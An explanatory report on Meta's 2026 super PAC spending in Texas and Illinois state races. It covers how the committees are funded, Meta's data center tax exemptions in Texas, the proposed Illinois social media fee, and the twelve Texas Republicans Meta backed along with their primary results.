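# Meta's super PAC spending in the 2026 Texas and Illinois state races

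## How Meta set up its super PACs, August 2025 to February 2026

Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, began paying for campaign advertising in state elections in February 2026, starting with Texas, where it backed twelve Republicans, and Illinois, where it backed four Democrats for the state House of Representatives. It spent the money through political committees it had founded over the previous six months, with a combined budget of $65 million. This was a large change for Meta. According to a New York Times report of 18 February 2026, quoted by the news site Common Dreams, the company had been cautious about campaigns, making small donations from a corporate committee and contributing to presidential inaugurations.

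State legislatures can regulate AI products, social media and the building of data centers without waiting for Congress, which had passed little technology law. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of President Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill Act, but the ban did not get enough votes, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. State legislatures therefore remained free to pass AI laws, and a company worried about regulation had good reason to pay attention to who sat in them.

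### Super PACs, and who keeps their records

A super PAC (political action committee) may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it gives no money to candidates and does not coordinate with their campaigns. Its donors can be companies, associations or individuals. Uncoordinated spending for or against a candidate, such as on television ads or flyers, is called an independent expenditure. Because the candidate has no say over the script or timing, the usual limits on contributions do not apply.

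In California, an individual may give a legislative candidate up to $5,900 per election, according to Johnson and Kimelman (2026), in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*, while independent expenditures have no limit. An outside group that spends $200,000 on advertising for one candidate spends about as much as 34 donors giving the maximum.

Super PACs are barred from coordinating with candidates but not with their donors, and Meta both founded and funds its committees. Nguyen (2025), in *Meta created its own super PAC to politically kneecap its AI rivals*, considered this far more unusual than several companies or wealthy backers pooling their money.

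Spending on state races is also reported differently from spending on congressional races. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) regulates money in elections for president and Congress, but not in races for the Texas legislature or the Illinois House. Each state decides who must register and what they must report. Committees that spend on state races report to the Texas Ethics Commission in Texas and to the Illinois State Board of Elections in Illinois.

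Meta's committees are 527 organizations, political groups registered under section 527 of the US tax code. According to ProPublica's *527 Explorer*, a public database of such groups, section 527 exempts them from tax because their main purpose is to influence elections, but their donors cannot deduct the gifts. Most must report their contributions and spending to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on Form 8872. A group that works only on state and local offices and routinely files public reports with a state can be exempt from this requirement. Forge the Future Project and Making Our Tomorrow, the committees Meta used in Texas and Illinois, file Form 8872. Their IRS reports give the overall totals, and readers can look in the state reports for what each candidate got.

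Anyone tracking Meta's money has to combine filings from state agencies and the IRS, which fewer people read than Federal Election Commission (FEC) reports. Lloyd Mayer, a law professor at Notre Dame, told ProPublica that FEC reports are "a lot more searchable and therefore a lot more visible", which makes it easier for reporters, opponents and investigators to find information in them.

Two other networks of AI super PACs, one with money from OpenAI's president and investors and the other with Anthropic's chief executive among its donors, spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a candidate in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). A primary is the election in which a party's voters choose their candidate for the general election. Johnson and Kimelman put total spending on all of California's Assembly and Senate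 races at a little over $128 million by 29 October 2026. The two networks therefore spent about a sixth as much on one congressional primary as was spent on the races for an entire state legislature, and an expensive one.

A few hundred thousand dollars would barely have been noticed in that New York race. In a state House primary, where turnout is low and many candidates can afford few ads of their own, the same amount can pay for much of the advertising voters see.

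### California first, then the other states

Meta started in its home state, where it filed papers in August 2025 for a super PAC called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California and put $20 million into it. The committee was to support state candidates from either party who favored light regulation of technology, especially AI. CDO Magazine's *Meta to Launch California Super PAC Backing AI-Friendly Candidates* (2025) quoted the complaint behind it, that "Sacramento's regulatory environment could stifle innovation".

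News of the California committee came out on the same day as news of Leading the Future, a bigger and more conventional group. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were putting $100 million into the group, which aims for a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. Meta's committees work on the same problem at the state level, where a company can still try to influence who writes the laws if Congress does not override them.

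Meta launched a national version, the American Technology Excellence Project, on 23 September 2025. Meta spokesperson Rachel Holland would say only that the company was investing "tens of millions", and could not yet name the states, according to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025). Meta ultimately invested $45 million. That made the committee one of the ten largest organizations in ProPublica's database by contributions over the latest two years of data, level with the Democratic Legislative Campaign Committee, the national party body that works to elect Democrats to state legislatures.

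Meta described the project as a response to the number of state bills. Holland counted about 1,100 state proposals on technology in 2025 and argued that badly drafted ones could hurt the United States in its AI race with China. Brian Rice, Meta's vice president of public policy, complained of a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" and said the company would support state candidates who "embrace AI development, champion the U.S. technology industry" and defend American leadership in technology.

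Lucas Hansen, founder of the nonprofit CivAI, told CIO Dive it was "a bit surprising" how hard AI companies were pushing back, since the proposed rules were not strict. Hansen thought the companies were preparing for much bigger demands later. That explanation seems fair, given that the committee had $45 million before it named a state where it would spend.

Meta gave the project three aims: defending American technology companies, advocating for AI progress, and putting parents in charge of how their children use apps and AI. The third aim has less to do with AI than the other two, and it has a commercial side. On its political engagement page, Meta says it wants laws requiring app stores to check a user's age and get a parent's approval before a child downloads an app. Such laws would place the duty on the companies that run the stores, chiefly Apple and Google. A candidate could therefore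 be useful to Meta without holding a strong view on AI.

Brian Baker, a Republican strategist, and Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm, took charge of the American Technology Excellence Project. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had hired Baker ahead of the 2024 election to improve relations with Republican officials, according to Quartz, which cited the New York Times. Inside Meta, the head of global policy oversees all corporate political activity, and a committee of independent board members oversees the policy on contributions.

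Meta also says it does not make campaign contributions expecting anything in return. This can be consistent with the purpose Rice described, because a super PAC that helps elect people who already agree with its sponsor does not need to ask them for anything afterwards.

### The two partisan committees

Meta set up one super PAC, Forge the Future Project, to back Republicans and another, Making Our Tomorrow, to back Democrats. It probably separated them because a Republican running in a Texas primary gains little from the help of a group that also backs Democrats in Illinois. Baker and Hilltop continued to run the operation, together with Peter Kauffman.

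Making Our Tomorrow and Forge the Future Project existed for about three months before the public heard of them. ProPublica's pages on the two committees show first IRS reporting periods starting on 18 November 2025 for Making Our Tomorrow and 20 November for Forge the Future Project. Both reported no income and no spending for the rest of that year. The New York Times revealed them on 18 February 2026, in the week the advertising was to begin. On an older version of its political engagement page, Meta named only the California committee and the American Technology Excellence Project, which it described as "newly formed" organizations. The current version lists all four committees.

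| Committee | Start | Task | Money received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California | August 2025 | State candidates of both parties in California | $20 million |
| American Technology Excellence Project | September 2025 | Umbrella committee for all other states | $45 million |
| Forge the Future Project | November 2025 | Republicans, beginning in Texas | $2.75 million by 31 March 2026 |
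| Making Our Tomorrow | November 2025 | Democrats, beginning in Illinois | $2.75 million by 31 March 2026 |

Meta gives money to the American Technology Excellence Project, the umbrella committee that finances the company's spending outside California. That committee funds Forge the Future and Making Our Tomorrow, the two partisan committees that buy the advertising. They have separate treasurers, Khaki Brownlow at Forge the Future and Nhi Pham at Making Our Tomorrow. Their IRS records give the same purpose, to "support or oppose the election of state and local candidates", and both list Meta Platforms as a related organization.

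Neither name indicates that a social media company is paying. But Texas law requires a political committee of this type to include in its name the name of any corporation that establishes, administers or controls it, so Forge the Future's filings there have Meta's name in the committee's title. Anyone who looks up the committee at the Texas Ethics Commission can see the connection, though it may be harder to find for a voter who has only a flyer.

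Company representatives told the New York Times that Meta would back incumbents or enter races for open seats, and would not try to unseat anyone.

Sledge traces the new corporate committees to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Fairshake's approach, which made single-industry super PACs famous, was to build up a very large fund, punish candidates who opposed the rules the industry wanted, and reward allies in both parties. Meta's approach is milder because it rewards allies without punishing opponents.

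The caution makes sense for a company that will need votes and permits for years. An official who survives an attack stays in office and knows who paid for it. Attacks can also backfire during the campaign. Bores, whom Leading the Future was trying to defeat in New York, told CNN in February that constituents were getting in touch because of the group's text messages, and that its aggression was helping his campaign. Still, Meta's rule only reduces the risk. If Meta's choice for an open seat loses, the winner enters the legislature having just beaten a candidate Meta spent money to support.

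Some early coverage mistook the state races for congressional ones. Common Dreams, summarizing the Times, wrote that Making Our Tomorrow would work on congressional races in Illinois and Forge the Future on those in Texas. The mistake was easy to make because Leading the Future was spending on congressional candidates in the same months.

Federal law alone does not settle whether the committees are limited to state races. Corporations cannot donate to candidates for Congress, as Meta's page notes, but they can fund a super PAC that spends independently on congressional races. Where the committees registered, and for what purpose, is better evidence. ProPublica's database, which leaves out any group that the FEC regulates, includes the umbrella committee and both partisan ones. Meta says all four committees support the election of state candidates.

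### How much of the $65 million was for Texas and Illinois

The $65 million combines the $20 million for California with the $45 million for the umbrella committee, and it was not new money in February. POLITICO had reported the total on 2 February, in a story that AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026) excerpts. A week later, American Promise's *Campaign Finance Roundup February 2026* (2026), a newsletter from a group that campaigns against big money in politics, gave the split. The Times report of 18 February added two committees but did not change the total. Forge the Future and Making Our Tomorrow get their money from the umbrella committee, so adding their income to the $65 million would count the same dollars twice.

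By the end of March 2026, when both Texas and Illinois had held their primaries, the two partisan committees had received $2.75 million each. The combined $5.5 million was about 8 percent of the $65 million budget. Forge the Future had spent $1.36 million and Making Our Tomorrow $694,332, for a total of roughly $2.05 million, or 3 percent of the budget.

Even these figures are only a rough guide to spending in Texas and Illinois. They cover everything a committee pays for, including its running costs and any work in other states, and they stop before the May runoff in Texas, held for primaries where no candidate had passed 50 percent. But they give the right order of magnitude. Headlines about a $65 million campaign beginning in Texas and Illinois were accurate about the total budget but could easily mislead readers about spending in the two states, where the opening round cost a few million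 dollars at most.

The budget later shrank. *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) cites a New York Times report of 16 October that Meta had taken back $25 million. The American Technology Excellence Project refunded $22 million in two payments in July and August, and the California committee refunded $3 million in August. That left $40 million of Meta's original money, with $17 million for California and $23 million for all the other states combined. The refunds came after the Texas and Illinois primaries, so they did not reduce the spring spending there, but they cut Meta's full-year budget for state races outside California by almost half.

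A Meta spokesperson called the refunds part of "adjustments" and would not say more. Other AI donors were pulling back at about the same time. Brockman reportedly canceled a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future, and Sledge found that the AI networks active in congressional races had cut their spending sharply after the primaries. Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the networks had realized how unpopular AI had become. Meta may have had the same reason, but it mostly backs incumbents and candidates for open seats, so it could also have had fewer races worth funding after the primaries.

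## What Meta had at stake in Texas and Illinois

Meta had different interests in the two states when the advertising began in February 2026. In Texas, it was investing billions of dollars in data centers to train and run its AI, and it relied on a state tax exemption whose cost to Texas was rising fast. Meta also had a large data center in Illinois, but the newer threat there was to its main business. The week the ads started, Governor JB Pritzker proposed a monthly fee on large social media platforms, based on how many people in Illinois use them.

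### Three data center campuses in Texas

Meta has campuses in Fort Worth, Temple and El Paso. By October 2025 it had invested more than $10 billion in Texas and had more than 2,500 full-time employees there, according to Meta's *Breaking Ground on Our New AI-Optimized Data Center in El Paso* (2025).

Fort Worth is the oldest campus and predates the AI boom. Meta, then called Facebook, chose the city in 2015 and opened the first building two years later. It originally planned to invest $1 billion and create 100 jobs in return for a 20-year property tax abatement (an agreement to waive part of the tax) worth $146.7 million. Those figures come from *Subsidy Tracker Individual Entry*, in a database run by Good Jobs First, a nonprofit that tracks public subsidies to companies. Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation records show two more buildings due for completion in 2020, with a combined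 area of a million square feet and an estimated cost of $531 million. The first building alone has a capacity of 54 megawatts, according to Cleanview, which tracks such projects. That is enough for about 38,000 homes, at the rate of 700,000 homes per gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) given in The Texas Tribune's *Texas is giving data centers more than $1 billion in tax breaks* (2026).

Meta's data center in Temple, in central Texas, began in 2022 as an $800 million project of about 900,000 square feet on 393 acres, according to the City of Temple's *Meta to build new Hyperscale Data Center in Temple*. The city waived 75 percent of the project's city property tax for ten years and offered grants for the following ten, The Dallas Express reported. Meta had partly built a conventional data center there by 2023, but then demolished it and started again with a design suited to AI. Epoch AI's *Meta Temple*,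 an entry in the research group's directory of large data centers, puts the rebuilt campus at 178 megawatts of power for computing equipment and $6.7 billion in capital cost. BTW Media reports a far lower cost, a little over $1.2 billion on completion, and nearly 100 permanent jobs. Epoch AI's figure is probably higher because it includes the AI chips, which can cost several times as much as the buildings. Meta opened the campus in 2026.

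El Paso is by far the biggest commitment. In December 2023 the city and county approved tax agreements for an $800 million project. By the time Meta announced it in October 2025, the cost had risen to $1.5 billion for a 1,000-acre site near the New Mexico state line that was to open by 2028 (Mendoza-Moyers, 2025, *Meta to build $1.5 billion data center in Northeast El Paso*). Meta said then that the site could grow to one gigawatt. On 26 March 2026, about three weeks after the Texas primary, it confirmed that size and raised the investment to more than $10 billion. The public figure was therefore still $1.5 billion when the advertising began, though Meta presumably had some idea of the increase to come.

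A site this large needs its own power plant. El Paso Electric, the local utility, plans to supply it from a 366-megawatt gas plant next door. KVIA, a local television station, reported that Meta would pay the plant's estimated $473 million cost. The plant would serve only the data center for five years from 2027. Argus Media's *Meta funds El Paso nat gas plant as interim power fix* (2026) raised the question of how the state would protect other customers from the cost after that. Meta also promises to match the site's electricity use with renewable energy. It can do this while the site runs on gas, because matching means paying for an equal amount of clean power, which can come from elsewhere on the grid.

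Local residents also worry about water. Meta's agreement with the city utility lets it use an average of up to 750,000 gallons a day at first and 1.5 million once the campus is complete. The Marathon oil refinery in El Paso bought 1.1 million gallons a day in the year before the announcement. Brad Davis, who manages Meta's relations with data center communities, told Mendoza-Moyers that Meta would use far less than the limit because the cooling system recirculates its water.

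Accounts differ on how long Meta's El Paso tax deal lasts. Mendoza-Moyers describes an 80 percent abatement of city property taxes over 35 years, while The Texas Tribune gives 15 years. Good Jobs First gives the most detailed account, based on the contracts. It says the city and county agreements last 35 years, and each of up to five construction phases gets its own 25-year abatement within that time. It estimates the property tax savings at $110 million per phase, or $550 million for all five. Road improvements and an estimate for state sales tax bring the total to $687.6 million. Meta would have to invest about $14 billion to receive the full amount, but the contract requires it to invest only $800 million and create 50 jobs.

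| Campus | Investment | Power | Local tax break | State tax exemption began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Worth | $1 billion planned in 2015 | 54 megawatts in the first building alone | 20-year property tax abatement | June 2015 |
| Temple | $800 million planned in 2022, later over $1.2 billion | 178 megawatts (estimate) | 75 percent of city property tax for ten years, then grants | February 2022 |
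| El Paso | $1.5 billion in October 2025, over $10 billion from March 2026 | Up to 1,000 megawatts | 80 percent of city and county property tax, 25 years per phase | September 2025 |

Local governments would find it hard to back out of these deals. When opposition grew in El Paso, lawyers advised the council that ending the agreements without cause could cost the city more than $1 billion, according to the City of El Paso (2026). The city also expected more than $400 million in tax revenue from the project over 25 years. Meta faced a larger political risk at the state level, where legislators could change the sales tax rules.

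### The sales tax exemption and the comptroller

Texas waives its 6.25 percent sales tax on most of what goes into a qualifying data center. The exempt purchases include servers, software, cooling systems, emergency generators and electricity, according to the Texas Comptroller's *State Sales Tax Exemption for Qualifying Data Centers*. The Legislature created the exemption in 2013 and added a category for larger projects in 2015.

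All three Meta campuses are in the larger category, which gets the exemption for 20 years. To qualify, a project must have at least 250,000 square feet, and the companies behind it must invest $500 million and create 40 jobs within five years. They must also pay to reserve 20 megawatts of transmission capacity. Smaller data centers need 100,000 square feet, a $200 million investment and 20 jobs, and get the exemption for 10 or 15 years.

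The exemption is worth a lot to a company building AI data centers, because most of the money goes on equipment. Meta avoids $62.5 million in state tax on every $1 billion of exempt purchases. If $5 billion of the $6.7 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the Temple campus went on such purchases, Meta would save about $310 million there. The $2.75 million that Meta's Republican committee had received by the end of March 2026 equals the state tax on $44 million of equipment, which is less than half a percent of the new El Paso budget.

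Meta's actual savings are secret. The Texas Comptroller's office refused to give The Texas Tribune figures for individual data centers, citing a state law that protects competitive business information. Meta is also hard to find in the comptroller's public register, because *Data Centers in Texas* lists its campuses under the names of subsidiaries: Winner LLC for Fort Worth, Polmer LLC for Temple and Wurldwide LLC for El Paso. Good Jobs First identifies Winner as a Meta company, and the El Paso city government confirms that Wurldwide is the Meta project. A construction filing at the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation gives Polmer's address as 1 Meta Way in Menlo Park, California.

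The register shows that Meta also uses the exemption outside its own campuses. Polmer is the sole occupant of two data centers that belong to other companies. The comptroller's office certified Temple Data Center from 21 January 2026, four weeks before the advertising, and Stampede from 21 May.

The comptroller, the elected official who collects Texas's taxes and manages the state's money, administers the exemption. The office certifies each data center, audits it after five years, and checks every year that the jobs still exist. If a data center has not met its conditions, the comptroller cancels the certification and the companies owe all the tax they avoided, with penalties and interest.

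The first audits showed that this power is real. Officials told a Senate committee in July 2026 that they had audited only 20 of 138 qualified data centers and found six in breach, at least four of them for creating too few jobs, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Meta's Temple campus reaches the five-year mark in February 2027 and its El Paso campus in September 2030, so both audits fall within the four-year term of the comptroller whom Texans were to elect in November 2026. Kelly Hancock was acting comptroller when the advertising began, and candidates for the full term were on the ballot in the March primary.

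Only the Legislature, not the comptroller, can rewrite or repeal the exemption, and the cost gave lawmakers a reason to try. It cost Texas between $5 million and $30 million a year from 2014 to 2022, more than $150 million in 2023, and at least $1.3 billion in 2026. In 2025, the comptroller's office forecast that the state would lose about $3.2 billion over two years. By July 2026, its chief revenue estimator said that figure was too low, because the office had approved another 59 data centers that year and expected to approve about ten more each month.

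### Texas's AI law and the Hood County dispute

Texas already had a general AI law when Meta began spending, though not a strict one. Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act in June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits developing or deploying AI with intent to cause certain harms, such as encouraging suicide or crime, discriminating unlawfully, or producing child sexual abuse material. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation. Legislators had dropped an earlier version that would have made companies assess the risks of AI used in important decisions such as hiring and lending. The law also bars cities and counties from adopting their own AI rules.

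A company like Meta could easily accept this law. The risk was that a later Legislature would return to the stricter version. In February 2026, though, the most prominent dispute over AI in Texas was about where companies could put data centers.

Hood County, about 40 miles southwest of Fort Worth, had at least four proposed data centers. The biggest, Comanche Circle, would cover about 2,600 acres near a town of 1,300 people and use up to five gigawatts, five times the power planned for Meta's El Paso campus. The Texas Tribune reported that residents feared it would take up to a million gallons of water a day, and that some already blamed noise from nearby cryptocurrency mining for their health problems. On 10 February the county's commissioners considered a six-month moratorium on new projects, which would have given the county time to study the effects on water, energy and air.

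Eight hours into the meeting, the county attorney read out a letter from Senator Paul Bettencourt and Representative Jared Patterson, both Republicans, to the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton. They argued that a county has only the powers that the constitution or a statute expressly gives it, and that none of these allows a moratorium. They asked Paxton to investigate any county that tried to impose one and to "explore any necessary legal actions", according to Texas Scorecard, a conservative news site. The commissioners then rejected the moratorium 3 to 2.

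News reports described the letter as a threat of legal action, and Commissioner Dave Eagle called it "just a threat letter". Bettencourt was asking the attorney general to act and could not have sued the county on the state's behalf himself. But he chaired the Senate committee that handles local government, so the commissioners had good reason to take the letter seriously.

The county's authority to impose a moratorium was unclear. Robert Paterson, a planning professor at the University of Texas at Austin, later told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the state had no "good test case" on whether counties can do this, but he thought a moratorium with an end date and a stated public health reason would have a good legal basis. The commissioners voted down a second proposal on 24 February, again by 3 to 2, and decided to ask the attorney general whether they had the authority, according to KERA (2026).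 Other Texas counties took up the question later in the year.

None of Meta's three campuses is in Hood County, and Meta was not a party to the dispute, so a six-month pause there would have cost it nothing directly. The outcome mattered more for future sites, because a county that can stop construction for six months can disrupt a schedule that billions of dollars depend on.

The dispute also divided the Republican Party, whose candidates Meta was backing in Texas. Three days before the first vote, the State Republican Executive Committee, which governs the party in Texas, had unanimously adopted a resolution on new data centers. The Hood County Commissioners' Court reused much of the committee's wording in its *Resolution on the Establishment of Additional Data Centers* (2026), which called for a special session of the Legislature. According to Texas Scorecard, two other state lawmakers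 sided with the residents after the letter from Bettencourt and Patterson. A Republican legislator could therefore please either the party's activists by restricting data centers or the industry by protecting them.

### What the Texas Legislature was expected to take up in 2027

The Texas Legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so the candidates in the 2026 primaries were competing for seats in the session that begins in January 2027. By late March, House Speaker Dustin Burrows and Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the Senate, had made data centers a priority for that session, according to The Texas Tribune. Committees in both chambers later held hearings on the power grid, water use and how much control local governments should have over where companies build.

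The tax exemption became the most valuable item on the list. In April, Senator Joan Huffman, the Republican who chairs the Senate Finance Committee, called its cost "unsustainable" and said she was considering a bill to repeal it. In July she repeated that she would file a bill to reform or repeal it. Huffman had voted for the original exemption in 2013, when data centers were smaller and far fewer. Her statements in April and July came after the March primary, so they cannot explain why Meta started spending in February. But the rising forecast already existed by then, and Meta had good reason to follow it because three of its campuses were exempt.

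The industry argues that Texas needs the exemption to compete with other states. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group for the major technology companies, warned that repeal could end Texas's rise as the country's leading data center market. He cited a study commissioned by the coalition, which credited data centers with $3.2 billion in other state and local taxes in 2024. Some older evidence suggests that the exemption influenced Meta. Area Development's *Facebook Plans Major Data Center Complex in Fort Worth, Texas* reported that when Facebook chose the city in 2015, the Texas side named the 2013 sales tax change among the state's attractions. But local officials often credit their own policies, and their account doesn't prove that Facebook would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

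Dick Lavine, a former analyst at the left-leaning group Every Texan, argued that cheap land and energy matter much more than tax. Nathan Jensen, who studies economic development at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that the state could end up with more revenue even if half the investment left, because it would tax the other half in full. He is right about sales tax on exempt purchases, since the state now collects nothing on them. The effect on the whole budget depends on how much other tax revenue the state would lose along with the projects that left.

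The effect of a repeal on Meta would depend on whether it covered existing projects. A repeal limited to new applicants would spare Meta's certified campuses but raise the cost of later ones. If the Legislature also ended the exemption for existing projects, Meta would lose it just as the company was buying equipment for its El Paso campus.

### Illinois: a data center, a nuclear plant and several AI laws

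Meta's Illinois data center is in DeKalb, about 60 miles west of Chicago. The company announced it in 2020 as an $800 million project and has since expanded it. In June 2025 Meta agreed to buy 20 years of output, starting in June 2027, from the Clinton Clean Energy Center, a nuclear plant in central Illinois owned by Constellation Energy. The plant can produce about 1,100 megawatts. The contract replaces a state subsidy, funded by electricity customers, that had kept the plant open and was due to end in 2027.

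The Clinton plant continues to feed the regional grid, and Meta counts its purchase from the plant against electricity it uses elsewhere. Rallies' *Illinois Pauses Data Center Incentives July 1, Impacting Meta’s DeKalb Expansion*, a short item on an investment site, misleadingly describes Clinton as the power source for a new AI facility. The deal still gave Meta a long-term interest in Illinois energy policy.

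Illinois had regulated particular uses of AI. A law Pritzker signed in August 2024, in force since January 2026, bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants and requires them to disclose its use. Another 2024 law protects people against unauthorized digital copies of their voice or likeness. In August 2025 Pritzker signed a ban on AI systems providing therapy. The therapy ban is the most relevant to Meta, whose chatbots hold open-ended conversations with the public, but none of these laws affects much of the company's business.

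An older Illinois law had already cost Meta much more. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit over software that recognized faces in users' photos, brought under the state's 2008 biometric privacy law. Texas obtained $1.4 billion from Meta in 2024 under a similar law.

### The February 2026 proposals in Illinois

Pritzker presented the social media fee in his budget speech on 18 February. Illinois faced a shortfall of roughly $2 billion, and the governor's office expected the fee to raise $200 million a year for education. Pritzker argued that the platforms had profited from people in Illinois and done "nothing to ameliorate the negative effects", Cutinello reported for The Daily Line, an Illinois political news service. Bloomberg Government's *Pritzker Pitches Social-Media Fee in Illinois Budget Plan* (2026) named Facebook and Instagram among the platforms the fee could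 cover.

The fee rises in steps with the number of Illinois users whose data a company collects, according to The Independent's *This state might start charging a social media fee*:

| Monthly users in Illinois | Monthly fee |
|---|---|
| Up to 100,000 | None |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 10 cents for each user above 100,000 |
| 500,000 to 1 million | $40,000, plus 25 cents for each user above 500,000 |
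| More than 1 million | $165,000, plus 50 cents for each user above 1 million |

Each fixed amount equals what a platform owes at the top of the step below, so the bill does not jump when a platform crosses a threshold. Suppose Meta has 8 million users in Illinois, a state of nearly 13 million people. It would pay $165,000 for the first million and $3.5 million for the other 7 million, at 50 cents each. That comes to $3.665 million a month, or about $44 million a year, which is more than a fifth of what the state hoped to raise from all platforms.

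The result depends heavily on how the state counts users. Every additional million users adds $6 million a year. If Illinois charged Facebook and Instagram separately and each had 8 million users, the bill would double to about $88 million. The proposal would also have stopped companies from passing the fee on to users, though this matters less for free services funded by advertising.

A fee of $44 million a year is small for Meta, which had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, but large next to the campaign spending. The $2.75 million that Meta's Democratic committee had received by the end of March would cover just over three weeks of the fee. The greater danger was that other states would copy it. No state had such a levy, but The Independent listed eleven where there had been attempts to tax social media companies. Since 1 January 2026, Chicago had also charged platforms 50 cents a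 month for each user above 100,000. The Illinois legislature later passed the state fee with the same steps, to start in January 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illinois to Tax Online Ads, Social Media, Prediction Markets*.

Pritzker also proposed a two-year pause in tax incentives for new data centers, out of concern that the centers were raising residents' energy bills. The state's sales tax break had recently reached $1 billion in value. The pause was much weaker than the moratorium in Hood County, because companies could have kept building if they paid full tax. The Rallies item suggested that the pause put Meta's DeKalb expansion in doubt, but that was probably an exaggeration. When Pritzker eventually ordered a halt to new agreements from July, the state said it would honor existing ones, according to PwC. The pause was a problem for Meta mainly if it wanted to build something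 new.

Illinois lawmakers were also considering limits on how algorithms deal with minors, according to Rallies' *Meta Pours $750K into Illinois Primaries Ahead of Social Media Tax Vote*. Unlike the fee, these limits could change Meta's products directly, because algorithms choose most of what people see on Facebook and Instagram. Restricting recommendations could reduce the time young people spend on the apps, and therefore the number of ads they see.

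### Stated and inferred motives

Meta says it backs candidates who favor AI and American technology companies, without citing a particular bill, tax or building site. The more specific motives come from news reports. The Texas Tribune mentioned Meta's spending alongside its Texas campuses and the conflict over regulating data centers, but did not say that these caused the spending. Rallies described the Illinois money as aimed at lawmakers who would soon vote on the fee, the incentive pause and the limits on algorithms.

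Meta's explanation fits the Illinois proposals rather poorly. The fee and the limits for minors concern social media. Recommendation algorithms are a form of AI, but the limits arose from worry about children on social media and had little to do with the chatbots and models that Meta's committees talk about. Only the pause in incentives was closely connected to the AI boom, and it concerned the tax on buildings and equipment. None of the three would have set rules for how a company develops or tests an AI model. In Texas, Meta's stated motive was closer to its interests, because a candidate who "embraces AI development" is also likely to welcome the data centers that such development requires.

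The timing also limits how much of Meta's spending the fee can explain. Making Our Tomorrow dates from November 2025, three months before Pritzker's speech, so Meta had already decided to back Democrats in some state when the proposal became public. But it may have expected the fee, given Chicago's tax and a failed attempt in Minnesota in early 2025.

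## The twelve Republicans Meta backed in the Texas primary

Eleven of the twelve Republicans Meta backed in Texas won their party's nomination on 3 March 2026. Kelly Hancock, the acting comptroller, lost by more than 30 points even though Meta had spent far more on him than on anyone else. None of the twelve races went to the May runoff, because the winner of each passed 50 percent in March.

Forge the Future reported receiving $1.365 million from Meta in February and spending more than $1.2 million of it on these candidates, according to Brandon Waltens of Texas Scorecard. The table gives rounded amounts from that filing.

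| Candidate | Office sought | Seat | Meta's spending | Republican primary, 3 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly Hancock | Comptroller | Incumbent by appointment | $495,000 | Lost to Don Huffines, 23.7 to 57.4 percent |
| Trent Ashby | Senate District 3 | Open | $194,000 | Beat Rhonda Ward, 62.3 to 37.7 percent |
| David Cook | Senate District 22 | Open | $174,000 | Beat Jon Gimble, 67.3 to 24.0 percent |
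| Brett Ligon | Senate District 4 | Open | $152,000 | Beat Charlie Miller, 74.5 to 25.5 percent |
| Cole Hefner | House District 5 | Incumbent | $38,000 | Won |
| Cody Harris | House District 8 | Incumbent | $38,000 | Won |
| Morgan Meyer | House District 108 | Incumbent | $29,000 | Won |
| Helen Kerwin | House District 58 | Incumbent | $27,000 to $30,000 | Won |
| Pat Curry | House District 56 | Incumbent | $27,000 to $30,000 | Won |
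| Caroline Harris Davila | House District 52 | Incumbent | $23,000 | Won |
| Lacey Hull | House District 138 | Incumbent | $21,000 | Won |
| Janie Lopez | House District 37 | Incumbent | $9,000 | Won |

### How Meta divided the money

Hancock and the three Senate candidates received about $1.015 million, a little over four fifths of the total. Hancock alone received about 40 percent. The eight House members received roughly $215,000, or about $27,000 each on average.

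Of the top four, Meta spent the least per voter on Hancock, at 24 cents for each of the about 2.08 million people who voted in the Republican primary for comptroller. It spent $1.68 per voter in Ashby's race, $1.72 in Ligon's and $2.03 in Cook's. A sum that could pay for several mailings to every likely voter in a Senate district buys much less advertising per voter in a statewide race.

The February figures are close to complete for the primary. ProPublica's database shows that Forge the Future had spent $1.36 million by 31 March, about $130,000 more than the total for the twelve candidates. That difference includes running costs as well as any advertising in the last days before the vote. Even if all of it went on late ads for the same candidates, their total would rise by only about a tenth.

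The committee received about $1.385 million more between the February report and the end of March, and it finished March with almost exactly that much unspent. In effect, Meta spent its first payment on the primary and saved the second.

Texas sets no limit on what an individual may give a candidate, as Lee notes in *Tech cash flows to Texas lawmakers debating data centers* (2026). A rich supporter has less need of a super PAC there than in California, where contributions are capped. But Texas bars corporations from giving to candidates, so a committee that buys its own advertising gives Meta a legal way to spend heavily on a particular race.

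### The comptroller race

Hancock had run the comptroller's office since July 2025, when Glenn Hegar left to become chancellor of the Texas A&M University System. State law bars the governor from appointing legislators during their terms, so Hancock, a senator since 2013, resigned his seat and became the office's chief clerk. Governor Greg Abbott then made him acting comptroller. The primary was Hancock's first election for the office.

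Three other Republicans ran for comptroller. Don Huffines, a former state senator well to the right of Governor Abbott, had President Trump's endorsement. He had challenged Abbott in the 2022 primary. Christi Craddick had served since 2012 on the Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in Texas, and her supporters included the chief executive of the pipeline company Energy Transfer. Michael Berlanga received much less media attention, according to Ballotpedia's *Texas Comptroller election, 2026*.

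Hancock was behind well before Meta's ads appeared. A University of Houston and YouGov poll in late January had Huffines at 33 percent, Craddick at 21 and Hancock at 13, with 29 percent undecided. Hancock had also been third in a poll the previous August. Meta's committee launched its first digital ads on 20 February, three days after early voting began and eleven days before primary day.

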